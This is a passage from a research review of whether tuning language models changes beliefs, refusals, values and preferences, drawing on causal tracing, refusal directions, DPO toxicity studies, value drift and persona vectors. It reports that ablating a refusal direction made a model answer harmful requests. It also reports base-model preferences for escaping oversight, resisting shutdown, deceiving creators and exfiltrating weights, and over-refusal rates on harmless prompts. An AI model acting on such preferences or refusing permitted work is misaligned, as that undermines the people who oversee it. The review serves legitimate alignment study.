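Even if tuning only rearranges old concepts, it may change more than a model's style. People often change their beliefs without acquiring new concepts. Someone who learns that a mushroom in their garden is poisonous already had the concepts of the mushroom and of poison. They now connect the two, so they stop eating the mushroom and warn the neighbours.

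A dictionary of latents mainly shows which contents a model can represent, not whether it holds them as beliefs or aims. To write a thriller, a base model must be able to represent a request for a bomb. After tuning, a similar representation may lead the model to refuse, so the old content affects its behavior differently. Galichin and colleagues argue that tuning mostly reuses existing representations, but they also conclude that their refusal case involves more than choosing a format.

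New representations can also be trivial. The latent for requests for detail passed the latent-scaling test, but it concerns only how much to write. A model could gain hundreds of such latents without changing what it treats as true or whom it will help. Counting new latents therefore tests whether tuning creates representations or reuses old ones, but it provides only weak evidence about whether tuning changed only style.

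Altering the model's internal state is a better test of how deep the changes from tuning go. When researchers removed a direction built entirely from latents that predate tuning, the tuned Gemma went from refusing harmful requests to answering about 90% of them harmfully. Reused latents can therefore strongly affect behavior.

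## Does tuning change what a model treats as true and what it refuses?

Tuning could change one of a model's attitudes and not another, and a count of latents would not show which. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore examined facts, truth, refusal and confidence separately in the same models. They mainly compared the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with the official tuned versions, called Instruct, and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. They found that the base and tuned models separate true statements from false ones in nearly the same way, but that refusal works differently after tuning.

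### Where a model keeps a fact

Du and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to label each sentence TRUE or FALSE.

1. Run the model on the true sentence and save the activation at every layer and token.
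2. Run it on the false sentence and save those activations too.
3. Run the false sentence again, but replace the activation at one layer l and one token i with the saved one from the true sentence.
4. Record M(l, i) = log( P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) ), and repeat for every layer and token.

A high M means that the activation carried information the model needed to judge the sentence. Averaging M over many pairs gives a map of the places that matter, which were mostly the subject, the object and the last token. Du and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and set values below 0.5 to zero. For Llama-3.1 8B, the maps of the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. One set came from data that other researchers had used for supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern also holds for facts that tuning is likely to have repeated.

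Part of this agreement follows from the design of the test. When two sentences differ only in their subject, the model's internal states first differ at the subject's tokens, and that difference has to reach the last token, where the model answers. Any competent model would probably carry it along a similar route, and setting the low values to zero hides small differences between models. Comparing Llama with Mistral, which were pre-trained separately, would show how high a correlation to expect from unrelated models.

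Du and colleagues also copied activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones. The new representations may hold facts the model probably learned before tuning, such as where Paris is, in a form better suited to answering questions.

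### One direction for truth

The maps show where a model uses a fact, but not how it distinguishes true from false. For that, Du and colleagues calculated a truth direction by taking a difference in means:

t = (1/n_true) · Σ h(s) over true statements − (1/n_false) · Σ h(s) over false statements.

Here h(s) is the activation at the last token of statement s, at a layer chosen from the causal tracing results. n_true and n_false are the numbers of true and false statements. If true statements have an average activation of (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), then t = (2, 0), and only the first coordinate helps separate them. A probe classifies a new statement by how far its activation lies along t.

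They built the probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives its accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Tuned probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
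| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe works about as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own probe does, and slightly better on three of the six sets. On the cities set, it also does much better on the tuned model than on the base model. Tuning seems to have preserved the direction while making true and false statements about cities easier to separate along it.

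Adding or subtracting t also changes the model's answers. Du and colleagues measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch between TRUE and FALSE. In the tuned model, the effect across the six sets ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with the tuned model's own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's. For "The city of Paris is in China", either direction changed the model's answer from a confident FALSE to TRUE with a probability of 0.94. The results for Mistral were similar.

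### Is the direction a belief?

The truth direction does well on the intervention test, since changing it changes the answer. But the answer is a single word, so the direction may only make the model output TRUE, without changing what it treats as true about Paris. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its directions for visitors also included flying to Rome. A comparable check would be to add the truth direction to the sentence about China and then ask the model how to get to the Louvre.

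It is also unclear whether the probe tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it. "Paris" and "France" often appear together in text, and a probe that detected such pairs would score well on cities and inventors. Negated statements can help separate the two, because "Paris is not in France" contains the same pair but is false. Herrmann and Levinstein found that earlier truth probes failed this check. Du and colleagues included negated statements in their causal tracing, but their probe results cover only the six sets in the table.

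Tuning could change a model's beliefs without changing its truth direction, even if that direction were perfect. The base and tuned models can share a direction that separates true from false and still place a particular statement on opposite sides of it. Suppose a base model was trained on many forum posts that praise a herbal cure for asthma, and tuning leads it to reject the cure. Only the activation for that one statement would need to move. Average accuracy cannot reveal such changes, so researchers would have to compare the two models statement by statement and list the statements that switched sides.

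Switches were unlikely in any case, because Du and colleagues chose simple, unambiguous statements. Developers don't tune models to change their answers to factual questions such as which country Kozhikode is in. Tuning is more likely to change how a model treats popular misconceptions, contested questions and statements about itself.

Earlier researchers found that tuned models are often overconfident compared with base models. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, units in the last layer that make the whole next-token distribution flatter or sharper while barely changing how the tokens rank by probability. They identified ten in each model. In five comparisons of base and tuned models, at least eight of the ten were the same in both and had nearly the same properties, so these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. The experiment also does not show whether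 a tuned model holds its beliefs more firmly or just expresses them more firmly.

There is good evidence that tuning preserves how the base model separates plain truths from plain falsehoods. This supports the claim that the ability comes from pre-training, but it leaves open whether tuning changes the model's beliefs on subjects developers try to influence.

### Refusal moves to a different direction

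For refusal, Du and colleagues used the same formula, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in place of the true and false statements. The refusal directions of the base and tuned Llama models had a very low cosine similarity, while their truth directions had a high one. To test each direction, they added it to a model's activations as the model answered 100 harmless requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if a phrase such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry" appeared at the beginning.

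| Model answering harmless requests | Nothing added | Its own direction added | Base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | (the same direction) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, tuned | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B Instruct refused every harmless request when they added its own refusal direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's. Removing the base model's direction also affected Instruct's refusals far less than removing Instruct's own. They conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version has little effect in tuned models.

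The model with only supervised fine-tuning does not fit that summary well. The base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, while the same direction made the base model refuse 59%. Du and colleagues call this case "abnormal" and suggest that supervised fine-tuning may make a model more prone to refuse, and that the preference tuning in Instruct may have reduced this tendency.

That explanation is hard to check because the first model is not an earlier stage of the second. It comes from a separate project, Tülu 3, which tuned the base model on its own data, whereas Instruct is Meta's official version. The two therefore differ in their training examples as well as in whether they had preference tuning. Adding the Tülu model's direction still made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, so two separate tunings of the same base model produced directions that both work in Instruct.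 One of the resulting models also still responds strongly to the old direction. The extent of the change seems to depend on the training, rather than tuning always causing a complete break.

The change may also be smaller than the low cosine suggests. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects what the requests were about. Instruct refused 98%, so its direction probably also includes the decision to refuse. The cosine may therefore compare recognising harm in the base model with refusing in Instruct.

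The set-up also differed. For Llama, Du and colleagues took the base direction from the fourth-last token of a plain prompt and the Instruct direction from the last token of Meta's official template. For Qwen, they took both directions from the last token and gave the base model a prompt with the usual chat markers. The base direction had more effect in Qwen than in Gemma or Llama Instruct. One small model isn't enough to show that the format was the reason, but running both Llama models on the same format would be an easy check.

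Counting refusals by their opening phrases may also overstate their number, because an answer can open with an objection and then help, as the tuned Gemma 2 2B did with the question about cheese.

### The direction depends on how the model was tuned

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem avoided the problem of unknown training data in a follow-up, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), by doing the tuning themselves. They tuned each of the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training on answers that began with reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and ORPO, a direct form of preference tuning.

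In all three families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. This supports the main finding of Du and colleagues, and it means that tuned models do not all acquire the same refusal direction. Comparisons with ORPO are less controlled than the comparison between the other two methods, because ORPO needs paired answers and used 11,179 prompts, while the others used about 20,000.

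Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often each model refused XSTest prompts, a collection of harmless requests that includes many that sound dangerous.

| Model | Base | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Gemma refused more than a third of these requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but almost none after fine-tuning that taught it to reason about harm. Both versions learned from the same training requests. They therefore differ in which requests they treat as harmful, which matters much more to a user than how politely they refuse.

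These figures again come from matching phrases, which works poorly on base models because they do not refuse in standard words. For the base Gemma, a separate classifier that judges content found 3.2% refusals, compared with 0.4% from phrase matching. Nguyen and colleagues tested one size per family, 8 or 9 billion parameters, and left larger models as an open question.

### Refusals before tuning

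Even if tuning changes the refusal direction, the mechanism that turns such a direction into a refusal could exist before tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too*, the post that compared base models with their chat versions, tested this by adding refusal directions to two base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The directions came from these base models and from their chat versions. Both base models then refused more than 88% of harmful requests, and some harmless ones.

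The later layers of a base model can thus turn a tuned model's direction into a refusal without being tuned themselves. In the feature-drift study of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, old latents accounted for only about a quarter of the refusal direction. Even if tuning created the rest, it may not have had to create the steps that turn the direction into a refusal.

For Gemma 2 9B, the post concludes that tuning reinforces an existing mechanism, while Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the direction. Both can be right because they tested opposite transfers. The tuned direction works in the base model, but the base direction has little effect in the tuned one. This may be because the base model refuses in response to a broad range of signals and tuning makes refusal depend on a more specific one.

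The post's third model, LLaMA 1 7B, gives the best evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text, because its developers collected nearly all of its pre-training data before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. Adding refusal directions made it refuse more, though the method worked less well than in Gemma and Qwen. Adding the base model's own direction often made it claim that it did not understand or could not help. Other tests also suggested that its refusals do not depend on a single direction. The researchers caution that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model, which could explain some of these results.

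The newer base models may refuse because of choices their developers made before tuning. Readers of the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text from its pre-training data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. Another reader suggested that a base model would predict fewer moral objections from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". If so, these refusals depend on the character named in the prompt, and a different label would remove many of them.

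Late pre-training data can also affect how readily a model learns to refuse, and the effect may not show until preference tuning. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ in the data from the last part of pre-training. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused harmful requests at similar rates, and none differed significantly from the version with safety data. After the same DPO training, their refusal rates diverged, and the version with safety data refused most consistently.

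### Toxic language after preference tuning

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to behaviour that tuning suppresses, using GPT-2 medium, a small model from before the era of chatbots. They found 128 vectors in its weights that were closely aligned with toxic language. They then tuned the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. After "You are such a piece of", the most likely next word changed from a swear word to "work".

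Tuning had hardly changed the toxic vectors. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, but many tiny changes across the layers together shifted the activations, so the toxic vectors became active less often. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors rather than removing them. A small change to the tuned model brought the toxicity score back to 0.458.

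*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-wrote, corrects part of this account. The researchers copied the tuned activations of the 256 most toxic neurons into the untuned versions of four models. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, and about 3% in Llama-3.1 8B. The rest came from small shifts across all neurons of the same kind. Slightly more than half of them pushed less towards toxicity than before and the others pushed more, leaving a net reduction. The toxic vectors again stayed almost the same, so the study corrects only the explanation of how the model avoids them.

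Their survival doesn't make the change superficial. Someone who stops insulting people still knows the insults, and we would judge the change by what they now do and how reliably they do it. A better reason for doubt is that the toxicity returned easily, which suggests that the new behaviour was not very robust. The toxicity score also mostly measures language, so a model that expressed contempt in polite words might score well. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence about a model's attitude to people than the refusal experiments are about its willingness to help.

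### Are refusal words only style?

A model's decision to refuse can vary separately from the wording of its refusal. LLaMA 1 and Vicuna both refuse some harmful requests, but LLaMA 1 does so in a blunt sentence and Vicuna with a lecture. The tuned Gemma, by contrast, objected to the cheese question and then answered it. The apology and the explanation are matters of style, so it is reasonable to treat "sorry" as a stylistic token when tuning shifts it.

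Whether a model refuses a request is not just a matter of style. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 21% in the Llama-3.1 base model to 98% in Instruct, while refusals of harmless ones stayed at 1% or below. Learning a new phrase would not by itself explain such selective use. Tuning changed which requests the model helps with, and the refusal wording reflects that change. This holds even though a change to the last step of the network can reproduce much of the effect of safety tuning.

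On a dispositional account, this change in what the model refuses is a change of attitude, at least in the Assistant character. A representational account would also require the model to refuse because it represents the request as harmful. The XSTest results suggest that some tuned models react to alarming words instead. A better test would use tasks where the model cannot simply refuse, such as picking out the dangerous step in someone else's plan or advising the person the plan would hurt. If adding the refusal direction made the model more wary in those answers too, that would be good evidence that the direction encodes a judgment about harm and does more than trigger a refusal.

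## Does tuning change a model's values and opinions?

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, but they rarely intend training on ordinary requests to change what a model writes about abortion or immigration. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that such training does change what models write on these topics, and that the direction of the change depends on the training examples. One of the largest changes they found was towards neutral answers, which makes it harder to tell whether the model's values changed.

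### Following a stance through training

They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They rewrote the prompts as questions, filtered out the factual ones, and drew 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, climate action and the death penalty. One question on immigration is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

Each model answered the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or be neutral. For a stance s and a topic T, the model's score is

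v_s(T) = the average of p(s | question, answer, T) over the 50 questions on T and the five answers to each.

Bhatia and colleagues treat the three scores together as the model's value on that topic. Averaging over 50 questions partly tests whether a stance depends on wording, since one oddly phrased question would hardly affect the result. GPT-4o's labels also seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with 92% of its labels, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

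They measure change in two ways. Drift magnitude is the score at the end of a training stage minus the score at the start. Drift time is the share of the stage's steps that pass before the score comes close to its highest or lowest point. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.50 over 4,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.20. If support comes close to its peak after 400 steps, the drift time is 0.1.

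### One base model, two sets of examples

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two popular datasets. The version of WildChat they used contains about 256,000 real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains about 47,000 instructions with answers, nearly all written by an older OpenAI model.

On immigration, tuning Llama-3 3B on WildChat raised its neutral score by 0.38. Tuning it on Alpaca raised that score by only 0.01 and raised support by 0.15. The shift to neutrality had a drift time of 0.09, or about 9% of the way through training. Copies of the model were saved only every 500 steps, and the first came at about that point, so the shift may have happened even earlier.

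The two datasets differ in the same way. Among the WildChat conversations related to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. The researchers compiled these datasets to teach models to follow instructions or to record how people use chatbots. They did not set out to teach views on immigration, but the models learned the stance of the examples along with the format.

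The base model's neutrality is less certain than the difference between the two tuned models. The base model received only the question and the word "Response:", and an off-topic answer would probably have counted as neutral. But both tuned models started from that same base model, so this can't explain why one became much more neutral than the other.

The result fits the claim about origin, because a base model can already write neutral and supportive answers about immigration. But two assistants made from one base model answered the same political questions differently, which is a problem for the claim that tuning changes only style. How serious the problem is depends on what the neutral answers mean.

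### How much does preference tuning add?

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and that ordinary preference tuning changes them little or not at all. They continued training their models on two standard sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that penalises moving too far from the starting model. DPO and SimPO train directly on the preference pairs. Like PPO, DPO compares the model with its starting version. SimPO does not, and it mostly stops changing the model once the better answer leads by a fixed margin.

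To explain why so little changed, they compared the answers in each pair and found that the preferred and rejected ones usually took nearly the same stance, which they call a low value gap. They then built a dataset with a wide gap by having a large Qwen model write one answer for and one against the topic in each of 9,453 prompts. They made one version with the supporting answer as the preferred one and another with the opposing answer preferred.

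The table shows the changes for three topics. The wide-gap results are for Llama-3 3B after training on WildChat. The UltraFeedback results appear to come from the same model, although the paper does not label them.

| Topic | Method | UltraFeedback: change in support | Wide gap, support preferred: change in support | Wide gap, opposition preferred: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
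| | DPO | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| | SimPO | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| | DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| | SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| | SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

The results in the UltraFeedback column do not fit the conclusion that ordinary preference tuning changes little. The stance on abortion changed little with PPO, but support for climate action rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both rises are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that Bhatia and colleagues cite as an effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

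A low value gap is also only part of the explanation. Widening the gap made a very large difference with DPO. But PPO raised support for climate action and immigration more with the ordinary UltraFeedback pairs than with pairs chosen to teach support, and SimPO had about the same effect with both. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so the longer training may have made up for the weaker signal.

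Bhatia and colleagues also trained DPO with a learning rate twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, which weakens the comparison between methods because each step could change the weights much more. The higher rate may explain some of DPO's large effect, which they attribute to the way it scores answers. On abortion, DPO raised opposition by 0.90, close to the maximum possible, although they write that it moves a model only partway towards a stance it did not already favour.

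The wide-gap results for models first tuned on Alpaca are not reliable enough to use, because the tables list identical drift magnitudes for a Llama model and a Qwen model. The WildChat results alone show that preference tuning can reverse the stance of a model's answers when the paired responses differ in stance and the training is strong enough.

### Is a neutral answer a value?

GPT-4o was instructed to label an answer "neutral" if it took neither side or avoided taking a stance, so the label covers several kinds of answer. Asked whether to stop immigration, one model might give the arguments on both sides, another might reply that an AI has no opinions, and a third might produce an unrelated list. All three answers would count as neutral, though only the first engages with the question.

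Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were more like refusals, while 38% gave a balanced discussion. They attribute this to GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. They don't report this breakdown for answers from the models trained on WildChat, but those models probably learned the same mixture. Much of the 0.38 rise may therefore come from a habit of declining political questions.

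This would also help explain the UltraFeedback results, where support for climate action rose by 0.20 and 0.27 while neutral answers fell by 0.18 and 0.24. An AI model rated the answers in UltraFeedback for qualities such as helpfulness and following instructions. A refusal would probably score badly on both, so preference tuning may have taught the model to stop declining to answer. If so, the training revealed a leaning that was already there, since the model mostly supported climate action once it answered.

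SimPO's results hint at such a leaning. When the preferred answers supported the topic, support rose by 0.43 on abortion and by 0.33 on gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights. When the labels were swapped, opposition did not rise on either topic. A general tendency to agree would not explain this, because support for the death penalty did not rise even when the preferred answers argued for it. But the Qwen model may have written better arguments for one side than for the other.

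A direct test would give the tuned model tasks that depend on an opinion without asking for one. For example, researchers could have it grade two equally good essays that take opposite sides on immigration. They could also ask it to advise a town council that must vote tonight, or to give a one-word verdict, and then repeat each test with different wording.

If a model grades the essays equally and gives the council the same balanced advice each time, it treats neutrality as a principle, which would itself be an attitude. If it refuses direct questions but keeps marking down the same side, its refusals hide a leaning. If its verdicts change with the wording, it probably has no settled view. Researchers should run the same tasks on the base model, because tuning did not create a leaning that appears in both models.

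Lake and colleagues' finding that a chat model consistently answered "both" to controversial questions is open to the same three readings.

### A forced choice can mislead

Opinion surveys seem to be an easy way to avoid hedged answers, since the model has to choose from a list. Researchers often skip the written answer and take the option letter with the highest probability at the first token as the model's opinion.

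Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether that letter matches what the model then writes. They asked six tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models 414 survey questions on public issues, ten times each, with the options in a different order each time. They identified the option given in each written answer with a classifier that was 99% accurate on labelled examples.

The mismatch reached 66.2% for the chat version of Llama-2 7B, so for about two in three answers, the first-token method recorded an opinion that the model did not express. For the 70B version, the mismatch fell to 13.3%. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, and the 7B model declined to answer up to 51.4% of the questions. But many mismatches were unrelated to safety, and some arose because tuned models often begin with a word such as "Sure".

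The first token is also sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the 70B model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, written answers changed less than first-token choices when the options were reordered. Some of that stability may come from refusals, since a model that always declines gives the same answer in any order.

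Factual questions have a correct option, so both the written answer and the first token can be checked against it. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that tuned models generally scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU when judged by their written answers than by their first tokens. This is a reason to trust the written answer more, since it shows that the first token can misrepresent what a model knows. It does not show which method better captures an opinion.

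Base models open with pleasantries or refusals less often than tuned models do, so the first token may represent a base model's answer better than a tuned model's. A study that compared models before and after tuning by their first tokens could therefore report a change of opinion when tuning had changed only the opening of the answer.

One alternative is to write the start of the answer for both the base and tuned models and let them finish it. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) did this to compare how much distress Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models express before and after tuning, scoring only the text that the models added. It found that tuning increased the distress that Gemma expressed. For opinions, an opening such as "On balance, I think" would skip the polite preamble without suggesting a particular verdict.

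### Preferences before and after tuning

Another way to study a model's values is to ask what it would rather do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after tuning, while also measuring its activations. They wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from writing poetry to helping with a terrorist attack, and had the model choose between every pair, in both orders. From the choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players.

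The base and tuned models had similar preferences overall, with a clear exception. The table shows the ranks of some activities among the 64, calculated from the published scores.

| Activity | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Work with a human as genuine partners | 1st | 2nd |
| Schedule meetings and manage a calendar | 39th | 42nd |
| Be free from human oversight | 23rd | 55th |
| Resist being shut down or modified | 24th | 51st |
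| Deceive its creators about its abilities | 33rd | 62nd |
| Copy its own weights to outside servers | 44th | 63rd |
| Give instructions for making bioweapons | 53rd | 60th |
| Help with a cyberattack on infrastructure | 63rd | 57th |

The two models' rankings are safer to compare than their scores, because the scores were calculated differently. Sofroniew and colleagues counted each of the base model's choices as a win or loss because its preferences were weaker, but they used probabilities for the tuned model.

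The base model already ranked bioweapons and cyberattacks low. Tuning most changed the rankings that concern human control over the model. The model ranked being free from oversight above scheduling meetings before tuning and far below it afterwards, which is hard to describe as a change of style. But the base model may have been continuing the kind of story in which an AI wants its freedom. In that case, the change would be in the Assistant character rather than in the network as a whole.

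However, Sofroniew and colleagues measured these preferences from first-token choices. They started the model's answer with a bracket and compared its scores for the letters A and B. This forces a choice between, say, fraud and stalking, even though a written answer might reject both. Asking about every pair in both orders cancels any bias towards one letter, but it doesn't show whether the model would act on its choice.

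To look for a cause inside the model, they built vectors for 171 emotion words. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, and the vector for "hostile" is the average activation over the hostile stories minus the average over the stories for all the emotions. In the tuned model, activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74). Adding the blissful vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303.

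The same vectors also predicted and changed the base model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the link between emotion and preference forms mostly in pre-training and that the tuned model uses it.

But these two vectors explain little of the tuned model's new dislike of escaping oversight. The blissful activation for being free from oversight fell from 0.006 to zero, and the hostile one barely moved, from 0.012 to 0.011. The blissful activation for creating something novel fell further, from 0.041 to 0.027, yet that activity rose from 7th place to 4th. Something else in the tuned model must account for most of the change, and model diffing would be a good way to look for it.

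### A change of mood

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured emotion vectors just before the model answered questions. Tuning raised the activation of "brooding", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and lowered "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The change was nearly the same for neutral questions as for upsetting ones, with a correlation of 0.90. Because the shift hardly depends on the question, it looks more like a change in general mood or tone than a set of new opinions.

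The sample answers show changes in both manner and stance. When a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them, the base model thanked them for their trust and expressed concern about their isolation. The tuned model expressed the same concern more bluntly, so only the manner changed. When a user asked about being replaced by a newer model, the base model answered that it had no personal desires and would accept the decision. The tuned model called obsolescence "unsettling", which is a different claim about itself.

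The concepts behind these vectors seem to predate tuning. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main axis among its emotion vectors again ran from unpleasant to pleasant and accounted for 26.7% of the variation, compared with about 27% in Claude. Hollowell warns that the two models differ in developer and family as well as in training stage, so their small differences don't measure the effect of tuning. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares base models more directly with their tuned versions. Its emotion probes worked equally well on both, although tuning rearranged the representations.

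### Persona vectors

The same kind of subtraction works for character traits. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, in a paper separate from the study of superficial knowledge, introduced persona vectors. They prompted a model to show a trait such as flattery or malice and then to suppress it, and averaged its activations each time. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages. Researchers can then measure how far fine-tuning moved the model along that vector:

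shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / ‖v‖,

where h_before and h_after are average activations on the same texts. If v is (0, 2) and training moves the average from (3, 1) to (4, 2.5), the shift along v is 1.5. The movement in the other coordinate has nothing to do with the trait.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the main finding, that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. When fine-tuning moves a model along the vector for malice, its answers become more malicious, and subtracting the vector suppresses the change. This result would pass the intervention test. But most of the evidence comes from training that planted or provoked a particular trait, not from turning a base model into an ordinary assistant.

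These directions, too, exist before tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona vectors from base models at many points in pre-training and added them to the tuned versions of OLMo-3 and Apertus 8B. Even early vectors changed the tuned models' behaviour, and later ones generally had a stronger effect. Tuning can change a model's default position along such a direction. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the traits that models showed without steering reflected their training. In a clinician's role, the models matched what experts considered desirable on 16 of 17 traits.

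Values are much harder to read from the shift without a trait vector to compare it with. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 versions of the base model Qwen3 8B, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. For each version, the researchers calculated the average shift in activations from the base model on 50 neutral prompts.

In all 276 pairs, the two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions. About half the length of each shift lay along one shared axis that seems to represent fine-tuning in general. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not produce opposite shifts, even after the researchers removed the shared axis. This may be partly because the prompts were neutral, since a model trained to be honest has little opportunity to show it when the prompt gives it no reason to lie.

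This result is also a reason to interpret Claude's change of mood cautiously. The shift is nearly the same for every question, so it might partly be a general trace of fine-tuning that happens to overlap with the vectors for gloom. Adding only that shift to the base model and reading its answers would help test this.

### Political latents

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* looked for differences between models without choosing a trait in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on two tuned models from different developers, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. One of the latents reserved for Qwen tracked alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. One of those reserved for Llama tracked American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is superior to other countries.

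They tested both latents by steering. Changing the strength of the Qwen latent turned censorship and pro-government answers on or off for sensitive Chinese topics. Strengthening the Llama latent made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no effect that they could interpret. The evidence that the latent supports a standing attitude is therefore stronger for Qwen. The Llama latent may only represent a way of talking that the model can adopt.

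These findings do not show that tuning created either latent. Llama and Qwen differ in both their pre-training text and their tuning, and either could be the source. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Party latent in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B, but this doesn't identify the source, because the two models share pre-training and both come from Chinese companies. Comparing the tuned Qwen3 8B with its own base version would show whether the latent came from pre-training or tuning. If the latent were already in the base model and steering it there produced the same censorship, tuning would at most have made an existing disposition the default.

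## Is a change to a few tokens a small change?

Much of the case for the superficial alignment hypothesis rests on the small share of tokens that tuning shifts, which Lin and colleagues put at 5–8%. That small share would show that tuning changed little only if the importance of a shift were roughly proportional to the number of tokens affected, which is false even in simple cases.

Suppose a user asks, "Should I tell my sister that her husband is cheating on her?" The tuned model writes a 300-token answer that begins with "Yes" and gives the sister's right to know as the reason. The base model ranks "No", "Not" and "Never" above "Yes", so the first position is shifted. After "Yes", the base model's top choice matches the tuned model's token at all 299 remaining positions. The two models therefore agree at 99.7% of positions, but the base model answering on its own would advise the user not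 to tell her sister.

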